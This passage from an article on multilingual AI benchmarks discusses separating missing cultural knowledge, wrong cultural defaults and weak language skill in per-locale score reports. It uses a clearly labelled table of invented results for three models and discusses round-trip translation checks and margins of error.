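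A shift can have causes other than culture. In MGSM, 48.3% of the questions shifted, although school arithmetic needs little cultural knowledge. Mistranslations like those that Peter and colleagues corrected are a likely reason, so a person still has to read each question that the method flags. For translated exams, it would help to compare questions within the same subject. If the culturally sensitive history questions shifted more often than the culturally agnostic ones, translation quality alone would be a less convincing explanation.

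The method could also find culturally specific questions that human annotators overlook. For example, if Chinese and American models of equal ability differed sharply on some of Global MMLU's clinical questions, the "agnostic" labels on those questions would be worth rechecking.

### What a score report would need to show

A report needs at least five scores for each locale to distinguish between missing facts, a wrong default and weak language skill. The table gives invented results for three models with identical scores in the first row, the only row many users would see.

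| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Japan, in Japanese, no country named | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| About Japan, in Japanese, Japan named | 57% | 80% | 57% |
| About Japan, in English, Japan named | 56% | 78% | 80% |
| Culturally agnostic, in Japanese | 84% | 84% | 60% |
| Culturally agnostic, in English | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Model A handles Japanese well but lacks facts about Japan. Model B has the facts but defaults to another culture unless the question names Japan. Model C also has the facts, but its poor Japanese keeps it from using them. Model A needs more training text about Japan and Model C needs more training in Japanese, but Model B may only need to ask users where they live.

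The first row should also show how many wrong answers fit each country. Without that count, a reader can't tell whether Model B defaults to answers that fit the United States or gives answers that fit no country. The report should state which language each set of questions was originally written in. The agnostic set should include questions originally written in each of the two languages, so that translation losses don't all affect the same one.

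A measure of language skill that doesn't depend on exam questions would be a useful check on the last two rows. Skorobogat and colleagues propose translating a text from English into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original. This method needs no reference translation and no judge who knows the other language. Across their six models, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings in seven languages, while INCLUDE scores had a weak negative correlation (−0.26). Both correlations are uncertain because they come from only six models.

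Every score also needs a margin of error, which most of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues left out. With 500 questions in each set, the margin would be small enough to detect the 20-point differences in the table but not a difference of two or three points. Asking 500 local questions in three ways and 500 agnostic ones in two would take 2,500 answers per locale, compared with 14,042 per language for a full run of Global MMLU.
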